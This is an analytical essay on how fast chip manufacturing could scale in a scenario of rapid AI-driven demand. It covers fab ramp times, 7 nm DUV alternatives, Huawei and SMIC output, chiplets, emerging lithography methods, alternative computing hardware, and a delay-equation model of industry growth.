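Four passes of 105 days each take 14 months, which is within the one to two years that leading-edge fabs have usually needed to ramp up. Four 50-day passes would take under seven months. If engineers also learned enough from each pass to need only two, the ramp would take a little over three months. Ramp time is the number of passes multiplied by the length of each, so the gains from faster wafer processing and better analysis multiply.

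### How recent processes ramped

TSMC's 3 nm process, N3, had a slow start. Chiam and colleagues write that the first version had yield problems and cost too much for the improvement it offered. More customers adopted N3 after TSMC released a simpler version with far fewer EUV layers. Output then grew more than fivefold between early 2024 and late 2025, though Epoch AI estimates that it fell by nearly a fifth at the start of 2025. Phones were still the main product then, so the dip probably reflects seasonal demand. Output growth is therefore an imperfect measure of how fast the engineers were learning.

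The 2 nm process, N2, has gone more smoothly. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reported in April 2025 that N2 had fewer defects two quarters before mass production than N3, 5 nm or 7 nm had at the same stage, even though it uses a new type of transistor. Volume production began in late 2025, but in July 2026 N2 brought in only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue, according to MADBOXPC's *TSMC acelera el despliegue de su proceso de 2 nm* (2026). Much of the delay between starting production and earning revenue is cycle time, since a wafer started in December would not be finished until about April.

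TSMC attributes faster progress on defects mainly to making more wafers and a wider variety of products, and N2 has both. Wang (2026), in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*, reported that customers had completed four times as many designs for N2 as they had for N3 at the same stage. Gizmochina reported that five fabs were ramping up N2 in 2026, so a lesson from one could help the other four.

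Samsung also began making 2 nm chips in 2025, but according to Focus Taiwan, its yield had reached only the mid-50s percent by May 2026. If that figure is for chips of about 1 cm², it implies 0.6 defects per square centimetre, and fewer than 1% of 8 cm² chips would have no defects. A process can therefore be good enough for phone chips long before it is good enough for large AI processors. Patel said in March 2026 that 2 nm was still suitable only for mobile chips.

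Rapidus is moving more slowly, as expected of a new company. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports that Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to New York to learn IBM's 2 nm process before transferring it to Japan. The company started its first lot in June 2025 and plans mass production for the second half of fiscal 2027, at least 27 months later. IBM had developed the process in a research centre, so Rapidus had no production fab to copy.

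### Whether AI could shorten the ramp

The Samsung engineer argues that no model captures how all the steps interact, so fabs need physical trials. Even a perfect analyst might be unable to explain a fault, because the fab's sensors may not record the data needed to find its cause.

Arithmetic supports part of this argument. An advanced process has 600 to 1,000 steps or more, so 180,000 to 500,000 or more pairs of steps might affect each other. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day starts about 4,200 lots in 105 days, which is enough to run thousands of experiments in parallel but not to give each pair its own lot. Engineers can change many settings on the same wafer, though, and probably only a small fraction of the pairs matter. If so, a much better analyst could find the important pairs with far fewer trials by choosing which settings to vary together.

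AI would be improving fabs that already control their processes closely. Fabs spend more than $20 billion a year on process control, the inspection tools and software that keep each step within its limits, according to SemiAnalysis. Even older fabs adjust their tools for individual wafers or lots. Chipmakers guard their yield data closely, so outsiders can rarely tell how much of any improvement came from machine learning. TSMC attributed its progress on N2 to the volume and variety of chips it was making.

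Rapidus may provide a clearer test of whether analysis can replace some of the production volume. It plans to feed data from every wafer into AI models, and Ishimaru claims that processing wafers one at a time will give it 100 times as much data. That won't necessarily improve the models proportionally, because many of the measurements will be redundant. Rapidus had not published a yield figure by mid-2026. If it reached TSMC's defect levels with one fab and few customers, that would be good evidence that analysis can replace some volume.

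Copying a fab that already works would avoid much of the search for working recipes. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* describes a central control system that runs TSMC's large fabs with the same standard recipes. TSMC says it transferred N2 between fabs 20% faster than N3, but it doesn't disclose how long either took. As a rough guide, TSMC has allowed 6 to 15 months in Arizona to go from first tools to volume production at 3 nm.

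A copied fab never matches the original exactly, because two tools of the same model can behave slightly differently, as can two chambers within one tool. Engineers therefore have to adjust each tool and chamber, but they know the target result and have a working fab to compare with. AI could make those comparisons continuously across every tool in both fabs.

### What this means for the first two years

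In the hundredfold scenario, a fab finished in nine months would have only four to nine months to start useful wafers. The table gives the estimated average yield of 8 cm² chips over that time. Both new-process cases use the defect densities from the earlier table. The copied process is assumed to start at 0.2 defects per square centimetre and reach 0.1 after one pass.

| | Time per pass | Average yield over 4 months | Average yield over 9 months |
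|---|---|---|---|
| New process | 105 days | 3% | 7% |
| New process with faster wafers | 50 days | 7% | 23% |
| Copied process | 105 days | 24% | 35% |

The starting densities are guesses, and engineers would make some improvements between passes. The gap between the cases is still large enough to suggest that companies in a hurry should copy their best fabs before they develop new processes. Cutting production time from 105 days to 50 would also leave nearly two more months to start wafers that could be ready in time.

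New fabs that copy an existing process would miss the improvement in compute per wafer that a newer process would bring, but over two years that loss is probably small. Compute per wafer has recently grown 25% a year, and even if all of that growth had come from new processes, two years of it would be a factor of about 1.6. By comparison, over nine months the copied process in the table produces nearly five times as many working chips per wafer as the new one at the same speed.

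## Older processes and chiplets as substitutes

If EUV machines become the scarcest input, AI companies could make some of their chips without them. TSMC's first 7 nm process, which Nvidia used for its A100 chip in 2020, needed only DUV machines. In an interview with Dylan Patel, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed going back to such processes. Each chip would do less work and use more power, but he thought 7 nm wafers might supply another 50 to 100 gigawatts of AI chips. Dylan Patel replied that compute might become scarce enough for the world to try this, though probably not on a large scale.

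### How much compute 7 nm wafers could supply

TSMC probably makes about 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and its close variants. *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (Global Semi Research, 2026) puts the output of the main fab for these processes, Fab 15B, at 4,500 to 5,000 wafers a day. Revenue gives a similar estimate. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports that 7 nm brought in 10% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or at most $4.7 billion. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, that would be up to 155,000 wafers a month. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, adds around 60,000 a month.

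The world total is less certain. SEMI counted capacity for 982,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2025. Subtracting up to 200,000 for 2 nm and the 320,000 or so that fabs actually made at 3 nm and 5 nm leaves about 460,000 a month. That is an upper limit, because some 3 nm and 5 nm lines weren't full and some 7 nm lines use EUV for a few layers.

Compute per wafer depends heavily on the chip's design. The table compares three Nvidia chips, all using 16-bit arithmetic. Their main dies are all about as large as a lithography machine can print.

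| Chip | Process | Main dies | Trillion operations per second | Per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 7 nm | 1 | 312 | 312 |
| H100 | 5 nm | 1 | 989 | 989 |
| Rubin | 3 nm | 2 | about 5,000 | about 2,500 |

A Rubin die does eight times as much computation as an A100 die, but smaller transistors explain only part of that. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best 7 nm process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the 3 nm process used for Rubin. The remaining factor of four comes from better designs, faster clocks and a larger power supply. Designers could apply some of those improvements to 7 nm chips.

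Huawei has already done so to some extent. Its Ascend 950, a 2026 chip on SMIC's process, has two dies with a combined area close to the H100's and does half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100. The A100 does about a third as much. Applying those fractions to the 2025 average of 35 H100-equivalents per wafer gives about 11 for the A100's design and 18 for Huawei's, assuming TSMC's yields.

| Wafers available | With A100-like chips | With Ascend 950-like chips |
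|---|---|---|
| 210,000 a month (TSMC and SMIC) | 28 million a year | 45 million a year |
| 460,000 a month (upper limit) | 61 million a year | 99 million a year |

If the recent trend continues, the industry will sell about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so even the lowest estimate would nearly double supply. But that estimate assumes that every current buyer of 7 nm wafers gives them up.

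The chips would also use a lot of electricity. Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts, or about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with an average of around 670 watts for the chips counted in Epoch AI's first sales data. With cooling and other overheads, 28 million H100-equivalents on A100-like chips would draw about 70 gigawatts. Dwarkesh Patel's range was therefore reasonable, but each gigawatt would provide only about half the usual compute.

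Little of this capacity is idle now. Fab 15B used to run at around 70% of capacity, and Counterpoint Research's *TSMC strengthening foundry leadership amid strong AI and packaging demand* reported unused capacity at 6 nm and 7 nm in a quarter when the newer lines were full. The fab filled up at the end of 2025, and TSMC is now converting part of it to make 25,000 wafers a month at 3 nm. If those wafers were used for Rubin chips, matching their compute would take roughly 125,000 to 200,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. Converting the space is the better use of it while TSMC can still get EUV machines.

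Using even older processes would add many wafers but little compute. The OECD estimates that China's fabs can process the equivalent of 1.9 million 300 mm wafers a month for logic chips at 20 nm and above, although this includes fabs that also make other kinds of chip. A 28 nm wafer holds less than a tenth as many transistors as a 3 nm one. Memory fabs can't help much either, since nearly 90% of them make only memory.

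### Whether slow connections would cancel the gain

Dylan Patel's main objection is that counting operations makes 7 nm look better than it is. A large model runs on many chips, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, served one of its models on 160. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about 0.1 terabytes a second between racks. If each chip does less, the model has to be spread over more of them, and more of its data has to move over the slower links between chips and racks.

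He points to Nvidia's two previous generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell. Blackwell does two or three times as many operations as Hopper, but its output is about 20 times as high when a model has to produce 100 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second for each user.

But Hopper and Blackwell use almost the same process, so smaller transistors can't explain that twentyfold difference. Blackwell has two dies in each package and faster memory, and its racks connect 72 chips at full speed instead of eight. None of these changes requires 3 nm. Huawei's CloudMatrix system already connects 384 7 nm-class chips, though each link has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

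The twentyfold figure also depends on the software and on how fast each user wants the answer. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which one Blackwell system, at the same speed per user, produced nearly five times as much text with one serving program as with another.

Patel accepts that designers could bring some of Blackwell's improvements back to 7 nm, but says some features of Rubin would be impossible there. His objection probably reduces the estimates in the table, because a 7 nm chip with half the compute would need twice as many links for the same job. Jobs that can tolerate slower answers would lose less. Halving the estimates would still leave 14 to 50 million H100-equivalents a year.

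### Printing 7 nm patterns with DUV

In one exposure, the best DUV machines can print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres, but the finest lines on a 7 nm chip repeat every 30 to 40 nanometres. Fabs therefore build up each fine layer in several rounds, a technique called multi-patterning.

One method divides the pattern between two or more photomasks. The fab prints and etches the first set of lines, then prints the second set in the gaps. Another method starts with widely spaced ridges. The fab coats their sides with a thin film and removes the ridges, which leaves two thin walls for each ridge. Repeating the process gives four walls for each original ridge. The walls are straight and parallel, so further exposures have to cut them into the shapes the circuit needs.

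Each round adds deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement, and a small misalignment between rounds can ruin the chip. If 100 extra steps each spoil 0.1% of the chips, 90% survive, but only 61% survive if each step spoils 0.5%. The extra steps also delay each wafer. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor.

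Multi-patterning can produce chips somewhat more advanced than 7 nm. TrendForce reports that SMIC is developing a process resembling 5 nm, and that Hua Hong, which used to make chips only on older processes, has joined the effort. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only about 20%, and thinks further progress with DUV would make each wafer slower and more expensive to produce.

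### What SMIC and Huawei have achieved

Export controls prevent SMIC from buying EUV machines, so China is the best test of making AI chips without them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gave a 2026 target of up to 1.6 million dies, enough for only 800,000 chips with two dies each.

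Huawei's output in earlier years is only partial evidence of how much SMIC can produce. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and that these supported much of its production in 2024 and 2025.

SMIC's yields are poor. Tom's Hardware reports that about four out of five dies it makes for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, fail to meet their targets, though some might work in lesser products. Joining two dies into one chip causes further losses. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites an estimate that only 75% of Huawei's earlier 910C chips survived packaging.

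Even so, memory limits Huawei more than processors do. A wafer has room for about 140 dies the size of the Ascend 950's. If 20% of the dies and 75% of the finished packages work, each wafer provides about five H100-equivalents. At 60,000 wafers a month, SMIC could make nearly four million H100-equivalents a year, over four times Huawei's estimated output. Phones and other AI companies use some of those wafers, but Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM.

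Some forecasters expected the HBM shortage to keep Huawei below one million chips in 2026, and considered ordinary memory unsuitable for running large models at scale. Huawei seems to have found a use for ordinary memory anyway. Half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips are a version of the Ascend 950 that probably has memory similar to a phone's. Huawei designed this version for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than writing the answer.

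Supply is still short. In September, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that Huawei had brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters but admitted it couldn't meet demand. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

China aims to increase its output of 7 nm and 5 nm wafers to 100,000 a month within two years and 500,000 a month by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. At five H100-equivalents per wafer, the 2030 goal would provide about 30 million H100-equivalents a year. At TSMC's yields it would provide more than 100 million, so better yields could matter as much as new fabs.

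### How chiplets raise output

Splitting a processor into chiplets leaves more of each wafer usable. The table shows yields from the simple yield formula at a defect density like TSMC's and at a much higher one.

| Die area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.4 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm² | 45% | 4% |
| 4 cm² | 67% | 20% |
| 2 cm² | 82% | 45% |
| 1 cm² | 90% | 67% |

Replacing one 8 cm² die with four of 2 cm² would nearly double the working silicon from a good process and increase it elevenfold from a poor one. The real gains are smaller because large dies have spare cores. Higher yield is probably why Huawei reduced its die size from about 6.7 cm² in the 910C to 4 cm² in the Ascend 950.

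Packaging losses offset some of the gain. The manufacturer can test each chiplet before attaching it, but if each attachment succeeds 98% of the time, a package with two chiplets has a 96% chance of working and a package with 16 has a 72% chance. A failure also wastes all the good dies and memory already in the package.

Connections between chiplets use more energy than wires within a die. Sending a bit to a neighbouring chiplet takes roughly half a picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), and sending it to another package takes roughly five. Moving ten terabytes a second would use about 40 watts inside a package, but about 400 watts between packages, as much as an entire A100. Putting more chiplets in one package saves much of that energy.

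According to Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS packages will grow from 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. The largest would cover about 12,000 square millimetres, including the memory, or a sixth of a wafer. Patel points out that 3 nm chips can use the same packages, so larger packages won't help 7 nm chips catch up. A 7 nm chip also takes up scarce packaging capacity while providing less compute than a 3 nm chip.

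Some designs fill a whole wafer. Tesla's Dojo put 25 dies on one wafer-sized unit, but had no room for HBM. Patel thinks it may still be the best chip for an older type of image-recognition network, but it is poorly suited to language models. Cerebras, an American chip designer, leaves the wafer uncut and routes signals around the defects. Its 7 nm version has 40 gigabytes of very fast memory built into the silicon, less than a third of the HBM capacity of a single Nvidia H200, so a large model would need many wafers.

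Huawei also plans to stack processor dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. Huawei reports 54% more transistors per unit of area and 41% less power use in its 2026 phone chip. Epoch AI expects the first AI chip with this design in 2030. Stacking shortens the wires and makes each chip more powerful, but every layer still uses wafer area, so compute per wafer rises much less.

### What 7 nm chips would still need

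Most AI chips made at 7 nm would still need HBM. While HBM is scarce, pairing it with better processors yields more compute per gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, and that this ratio will grow to nine in 2028. Diverting HBM from 3 nm chips to 7 nm ones could therefore reduce the world's total compute.

Memory also uses EUV, and by Patel's figures it accounts for about 40% of the EUV passes needed for each gigawatt of chips. If every processor switched to DUV, the same EUV machines could make memory for 2.5 times as many gigawatts. Total compute would be only about 1.25 times as large if 7 nm chips did half as much work per watt and kept the same memory per watt. It would be 2.5 times as large if designers also halved the memory per watt. Chinese companies make ordinary DRAM without EUV, so manufacturers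 could make HBM without it too, but with fewer bits per wafer.

DUV machines are in short supply as well. If we guess that a 7 nm wafer takes 50 passes through immersion DUV machines and that each machine averages 150 wafers an hour, the roughly 130 machines ASML expected to ship in 2026 could equip fabs for about three million wafers a year, enough for 34 to 55 million H100-equivalents. But leading-edge and memory fabs also need immersion machines for the layers they don't print with EUV, so sending them all to 7 nm fabs would delay the rest of the industry.

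Powering a year's output of A100-like chips would also be difficult, because it would take 70 gigawatts, more than three times what Patel expected the United States to add in 2026.

New 7 nm fabs wouldn't open much sooner than leading-edge ones. They need the same foundations, cleanrooms and pipework, and engineers still have to raise the yield. Work began in 2024 on a TSMC-led fab in Dresden for 12–28 nm chips, but Finviz's *Taiwan Semiconductor Shrinks Old Chip Lines, Goes All-In On Next-Gen Tech* reports that its equipment won't be installed until 2027.

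In the hundredfold scenario, most 7 nm wafers made in time to be useful would therefore come from existing fabs. Over the 13 to 18 months in which new wafers could still become working chips, those fabs could supply only about 30 to 150 million of the nearly two billion H100-equivalents the scenario needs, even with enough memory and power.

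## New patterning methods and other kinds of computing hardware

Making AI chips on older processes avoids EUV but yields much less compute per wafer. AI might instead find a replacement for ASML's machines that prints equally fine patterns, or a kind of computer that needs fewer leading-edge chips. Companies and governments are already working on both.

### How long EUV took

The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first EUV images in 1986, to an audience that SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* describes as highly sceptical. ASML began building a prototype in 2001 with a small team and modest resources, according to ASML's *Making EUV*.

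| Year | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1986 | First EUV images |
| 2001 | ASML starts work on a prototype |
| 2006 | Two prototypes ship to research centres |
| 2008 | First full-field test chips |
| 2010 | First pre-production machine |
| 2017 | First machine fit for mass production |
| 2018 | Mass production begins |

The last two dates come from Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators*, which gives 12 years from the first prototype to mass production. Seven of those years fell between the pre-production machine and one that chipmakers could rely on. Other accounts put mass production a year or two later.

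Engineers spent much of that time making the machines faster. The 2006 prototypes printed about five wafers an hour. Stoeldraijer, Ockwell and Wagner (2009) presented ASML's plan to reach 60 wafers an hour in 2010, 125 in 2012 and 150 in 2013. In 2016, a newer machine reached only 85 an hour in ASML's own factory. The main obstacle was the light source, which had to become many times brighter and run for months without coating its mirror in tin.

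AI could probably have removed most of the 20 years before 2006, which were spent on basic research, persuading sceptics and working with small budgets. The next 12 years would have been harder to shorten. AI could have designed better light sources and tested many at once, but each would still have needed parts, and some faults appear only after long use.

### China's EUV programme

China is trying to build an EUV lithography machine, which already exists elsewhere, so its programme gives some idea of how long development takes once the basic design is known. TrendForce cites a Reuters report that a Chinese team completed a prototype in early 2025, partly with components from older ASML machines. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.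 Mirrors are one of the biggest hurdles, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*, because China can't buy them from Zeiss and has struggled to match their precision.

If China's prototype produces its first working chips in 2030, it will have taken five years, whereas ASML's prototypes produced test chips within two. Knowing the design evidently doesn't make up for missing suppliers. AI companies outside China would have access to those suppliers, so they could probably move faster than China's schedule suggests.

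A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate EUV light source in October 2026. Li (2026) reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it produces 15 watts, about 3% of the power of ASML's current source. The company promises a commercial version in three to five years. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said that China had announced a DUV machine years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

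In July, Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use. These could add to the supply of 7 nm chips much sooner than a Chinese EUV machine could add to the supply of 3 nm chips.

### New light sources

The American company xLight wants to keep ASML's machines but replace their light source with a free-electron laser. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light, and a row of alternating magnets makes them swerve from side to side and emit EUV light. When it received $150 million from the US government, xLight (2026) announced that one laser outside the fab would supply up to 16 machines. NIST, the US standards agency, says the company plans to run its prototype with current EUV machines in Albany, New York, from 2028. xLight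 expects to be ready for mass production by 2029, according to heise online's *Pat Gelsinger wants to save Moore’s Law with new lasers*.

Free-electron lasers are the easiest of the alternatives to add to existing fabs, but the gain would be modest at first. *Reviving Moore's Law with an EUV FEL*, a presentation by xLight's chief executive, Nicholas Kelez, describes a plan to 2030 that includes three production lasers, which together could supply 48 machines. ASML expects doubling the source power to raise throughput by 43%, and a similar gain on 48 machines would add as much capacity as 21 new ones. ASML would build that many in less than three months at the rate it is considering for 2028. Mirror heating could limit the gain from much brighter lasers.

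Substrate, a start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants to replace the whole lithography machine. It uses a particle accelerator to make X-rays with a shorter wavelength than EUV light, so it can in principle print finer patterns in one exposure. Mirrors reflect X-rays well only at very shallow angles, and the method needs new photoresists and masks. Researchers at MIT made working devices with X-ray lithography in 1972, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s. But ordinary lithography kept improving, so chipmakers had little reason to solve the remaining problems with X-rays.

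Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025) examined Substrate's results in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*. The company has printed lines 12 nanometres wide and contact holes 30 nanometres apart, which is finer than a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure. It claims to align layers to within 1.6 nanometres, compared with about 0.9 for ASML's latest machines. The claims they list don't include how many wafers the tool can process per hour. They work at SemiAnalysis, which has dealt with Substrate since 2022, but they say the analysts had no access to Substrate's confidential information.

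Shorter wavelengths also increase random printing errors. Each photon at 6.5 nanometres carries about twice the energy of an EUV photon, so the same dose contains about half as many photons. The number landing on each feature then varies about 40% more, relative to the average, and more features fail to print. Doubling the dose would fix this but would slow the machine unless the source were twice as bright.

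TrendForce reports that Substrate aims to begin large-scale chip production in its own fabs by 2028. Patel and colleagues think the end of the decade is the best case, with two more years to mature the process, one for customers to design chips and one to raise output. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, was more sceptical and noted that the company had no product for sale.

Accounts also differ on the size of Substrate's accelerator. heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* describes it as built into the lithography machine, while Patel and colleagues refer to a fab-sized light source. A factory could mass-produce small accelerators, but each fab-sized one would need its own construction project.

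Inversion Semiconductor, in San Francisco, hopes to shrink the accelerator by using a laser to turn gas into plasma, which would accelerate the electrons over a short distance. 凤凰网's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026) reports a goal of speeding up chip production 15-fold, but the laser alone is still about 30 metres long and a test machine is years away.

### Stamps and electron beams

Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned template into liquid resist, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the template off. It needs no EUV source or large mirrors, and the template can carry very fine patterns. Canon put the first commercial model on sale in 2023 and shipped a machine to a research consortium in Texas a year later (Canon, 2024).

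A Canon system with four printing stations has reached 90 wafers an hour, more than the 75 that an EUV machine seems to average in practice. Alignment is a bigger problem. The best published result is 3.4 nanometres, while Patel and colleagues put the requirement for the finest layers at roughly 1 to 1.2. ASML's Sander Hofman, quoted in Innovation Origins, argues that pressing on the wafer distorts it slightly, so successive layers don't line up. ASML competes with Canon, but Canon's own figures support the concern.

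Templates also wear out. In one test, a template lasted 125 lots, or about 3,100 wafers. Printing 20 layers on a million wafers would use up around 6,400 templates at that rate. Dai Nippon Printing plans to start mass-producing templates for 1.4 nm-class chips in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan's DNP targets 2027 mass production of 1.4nm nanoimprint templates*. Even with those templates, chipmakers would still have to make the process work.

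Electron beams can draw finer patterns than EUV can print, and mask makers already use them to make photomasks. They are slow because they draw the pattern spot by spot. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 700 trillion spots 10 nanometres across. A beam that wrote a billion spots a second would take eight days to cover it, so a useful machine needs thousands of beams working in parallel. Mapper, a Dutch company that tried this, went bankrupt in 2018.

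A Russian project now claims that many cathodes working together could cut the time per wafer from two weeks to five minutes. TechRadar's *Russian startup claims five-minute wafer production* reports that the project's developers have built and tested the multi-cathode part and expect a prototype of the full machine in three years. Five minutes per layer is 12 wafers an hour, so six such machines would do roughly the work of one EUV machine. The machines could still be useful enough at that speed if they were simple to mass-produce.

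### Computing without ordinary digital logic

Hardware that computes differently could reduce the need for fine patterns. Running a language model mostly means multiplying long lists of numbers by the model's stored weights. Ordinary chips use a lot of energy moving those weights from memory to the processor.

**Analog in-memory computing** leaves the weights where they are. Each memory cell stores a weight as its electrical conductance. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, and the currents add up along a shared wire:

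**output current = sum of (input voltage × conductance of each cell)**

An analog chip can do a whole row of multiplications and additions at once on a single wire, but the answer is noisy, and converting it back to digital form takes energy and chip area. In 2025, IBM researchers retrained Phi-3-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, to tolerate this noise. It performed about as well as an ordinary version with weights rounded to four bits. The researchers simulated the noise in software, so they showed that such a model can tolerate analog noise but didn't measure the speed of a real chip. Many analog designs use mature nodes, which are older manufacturing processes.

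**Photonic chips** do the multiplications with light, which can carry many signals through the same channel with little heat. The American company Lightmatter reported in 2025 that its photonic processor had run image-recognition, language and game-playing models with nearly the accuracy of digital chips. It did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion per watt for Nvidia's H100 at its rated 700 watts. The optical parts are much larger than transistors and don't need EUV, but the chip still needs digital electronics to control them and memory to hold the weights.

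**Neuromorphic chips** imitate some features of the brain, usually by keeping memory beside each small processor and computing only when a signal changes. In early tests in 2025, Intel's Loihi 2 ran a specially designed language model with 370 million parameters up to three times as fast as a small Nvidia chip ran comparable models, and used half the energy. Intel makes Loihi 2 with EUV, so the tool shortage affects it too.

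IBM's brain-inspired NorthPole chip avoids EUV because it is made on a 12 nm process. A rack of 288 chips has run three copies of an eight-billion-parameter model very quickly. NorthPole saves energy and time for each user, but it uses far more silicon because each chip holds only 224 megabytes. Storing a trillion-parameter model at four bits per parameter would take about 2,200 chips, or 34 wafers, whereas four Nvidia H200s would have enough memory.

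**Reversible logic** is designed to recover energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat. Circuits lose less energy if they charge and discharge their wires gradually. Switching ten times more slowly cuts the loss per operation by up to a factor of ten, but the chip needs about ten times the area to do the same work in the same time. Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a 22 nm test chip had recovered some of the energy used by simple circuits, which is still far from running an AI model. Using more chip area to save energy would help if electricity were the main constraint, but it would make a wafer shortage worse.

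The published results are strongest on energy and delay, which matter less to chip supply than compute per wafer. A dense analog memory that could hold a large model on mature-node wafers would matter much more, because it would reduce the need for EUV and HBM.

### Whether superintelligent research could find a quicker method

The Samsung engineer lists five developments that would undermine the case for slow growth, including a new patterning method that bypasses EUV and can itself scale quickly. A superintelligence might find one. Physics doesn't require a lithography machine to use tin droplets or around 18 mirrors from one supplier, and electron beams already draw finer patterns. Kelez argues that the industry kept its present light source partly because it had already spent tens of billions on it. Substrate built a demonstration machine in two to three years, while EUV took decades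 of research. Today's engineers have explored only a few of the possible designs, so their failure to find one that scales quickly is weak evidence that none exists.

Once a new design was found, existing factories would still have to be able to make its parts in large numbers, and suppliers would have to be able to quickly produce photoresists and masks that work with it. The new machines would need to fit into fabs that already had enough etching and deposition tools, and the method would have to work after very few physical trials.

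How soon a new patterning method is ready depends largely on how many trials it needs. Building and installing an EUV machine would take about seven months even without a queue. If a new method needed three versions of a similarly complex machine, one after another, building and installing them would alone take about 21 months. In the hundredfold scenario, only wafers started in the first 13 to 18 months count, so the method would arrive too late.

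A much simpler machine might take three months to build and install. Two versions would take six months, and raising the yield of the new process might take another three to seven. Production could then begin nine to 13 months after AGI, which leaves at most nine months of the window.

The scenario would also require fabs to have roughly 1,800 to 2,600 machines at the start of the nine months. Making 40 to 57 million wafers with 20 fine layers each takes 0.8 to 1.1 billion passes, and each machine could do about 440,000 passes in that time at 75 wafers an hour and 90% uptime. A machine ten times as fast would cut the number needed to 180 to 260, but the rest of the fab would have to speed up too. Someone would have to build and equip the first factory to make the machines while prototypes were still being tested, and might have to replace its equipment if the design changed.

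A scenario can reasonably include the discovery of a new patterning method, but the author should state that this is an extra assumption on top of AGI. The timeline should give dates for the first working prototype, the first factory to make the machines and the first useful wafers. Without these dates, the author leaves out the delays that the scenario needs to explain. The same applies to a new kind of computer, which would also need software and models that work on it. Nanotechnology that could build chips without fabs would avoid more of these limits, but AI would still have to develop the first machines with existing tools.

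## How fast an industry that builds its own factories can grow

An industry with a two-year lead time can double in less than two years, because builders can start more projects each year while earlier ones are still under way. Its growth depends on both how much new capacity it can start and how long each project takes.

### The delay equation

Suppose an industry makes everything it needs to expand, including its own factories and machines. Its growth then follows a simple equation:

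**dK/dt = a × K(t − T)**

K is the industry's capacity, for example in wafers a month, and dK/dt is how fast it is growing at time t. T is the lead time in years. K(t − T) is the capacity the industry had T years ago, when it started the projects it is finishing now. The number a is how much new capacity the industry can start per year for each unit it already has. If a is 1, an industry with capacity for 100,000 wafers a month can start building another 100,000 in a year.

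*Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (Fabbri, Faggian and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of model to the economist Michał Kalecki in 1935. It also cites data from a sample of firms that took about two years on average to install a facility, in both booms and slumps.

If capacity grows steadily at a rate r, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−rT) when the industry started the projects it is now finishing. Putting that into the equation gives:

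**r = a × e^(−rT)**

Only one positive value of r satisfies this equation, and it is the fastest growth rate the industry can sustain. With a = 1 and T = 2, r is 0.426, because e^(−0.852) is also 0.426. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by r, or 1.63 years.

| Lead time (years) | Doubling time if a = 1 (years) | Doubling time if a = 10 (years) | How much faster growth is with a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
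| 0 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 3.8 times |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.40 | 3.1 times |
| 2 | 1.63 | 0.63 | 2.6 times |
| 4 | 2.31 | 1.03 | 2.2 times |

Lead time slows growth but doesn't cap it at any fixed rate. With a = 10 and a two-year lead time, capacity still doubles every seven and a half months. To keep that up, the industry would always need about eight times its existing capacity under construction.

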